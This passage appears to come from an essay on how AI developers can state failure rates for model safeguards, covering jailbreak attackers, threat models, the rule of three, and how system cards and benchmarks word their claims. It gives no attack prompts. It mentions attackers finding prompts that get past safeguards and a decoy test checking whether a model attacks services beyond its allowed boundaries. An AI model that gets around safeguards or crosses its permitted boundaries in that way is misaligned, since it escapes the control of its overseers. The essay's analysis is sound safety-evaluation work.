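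No sample drawn before release could have measured the failure rate after release, because the attackers hadn't yet chosen their prompts. Their choice also depends on the developer's defenses. If the developer had blocked the posted prompt, attackers would have looked for another. A Bayesian can still state a belief about the future rate, but before release there is no fixed frequency for a test to estimate.

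A developer can reply by making the claim conditional on a particular attacker. In the probabilistic threat model of Chouldechova and colleagues, the conditions specify what the attacker knows and can do. For instance, some attackers can refine their prompts against the target model, while others have to develop them on a different model and hope they transfer. The developer could then claim that an expert with ordinary access and 40 hours has at most a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. If 60 such experts tried independently and all failed, the rule of three would support that claim.

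But that may offer little protection against many attackers. If 100 outside experts each had an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

To keep the chance that any of 100 experts succeeds below 5%, each expert's chance of success would have to be below about 0.05%. Showing that would take around 5,800 experts who all tried and failed. The stated effort also applies only to the first success, since anyone can copy a published prompt in minutes.

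The risk from many experts is lower if their chances of success are correlated. For example, the 5% may reflect doubt about whether the model has any exploitable weakness, in which case 100 experts would be little more likely to succeed than one. We can't tell from sixty failures whether the chances are independent. A conditional claim is therefore most useful when the developer knows roughly how many attackers there are, for example because only a few vetted customers have access, or when the developer is comparing two models against the same attackers.

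### How standards and developers word their claims

Safety standards have dealt with the shortage of evidence in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aviation guidance that gives rules of good practice instead of a numerical limit on software errors, because available methods could not establish a limit with enough confidence. British nuclear guidance from the same period allowed a number, but designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general standard IEC 61508 falls between the two. It highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while noting that extremely low failure rates are hard to demonstrate that way.

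AI developers and benchmark organizations also state a probability in some cases and decline to in others.

| Document | What it claims | Uses or prompts the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 system card | About 0.056% of the model's replies will potentially violate the harassment policy | Future use, forecast from past conversations |
| Williams and colleagues | 95% confidence that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misbehavior more common than 1 in 35,000 | ChatGPT traffic in the period sampled |
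| AILuminate, grade of "Excellent" | Fewer than 0.1% of responses are violating | The benchmark's own hazardous prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra system card, Production Benchmarks | Error rates do not represent average traffic | The benchmark's own prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra system card, decoy test | No attacks on the decoys, but no proof that the model would respect every boundary | Two decoy services |

The two claims about use rightly depend on samples of real traffic, and the three about curated tests are rightly limited to the test items. OpenAI has not always kept to this division. For example, it called the Production Benchmarks conversations representative of production data.

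In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini call for much more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim such as a maximum failure rate. The claim about new misbehavior in GPT-5.4 gives a limit with 95% confidence, but a reader who doubts the researchers' assumption about their audit should be less confident in it.
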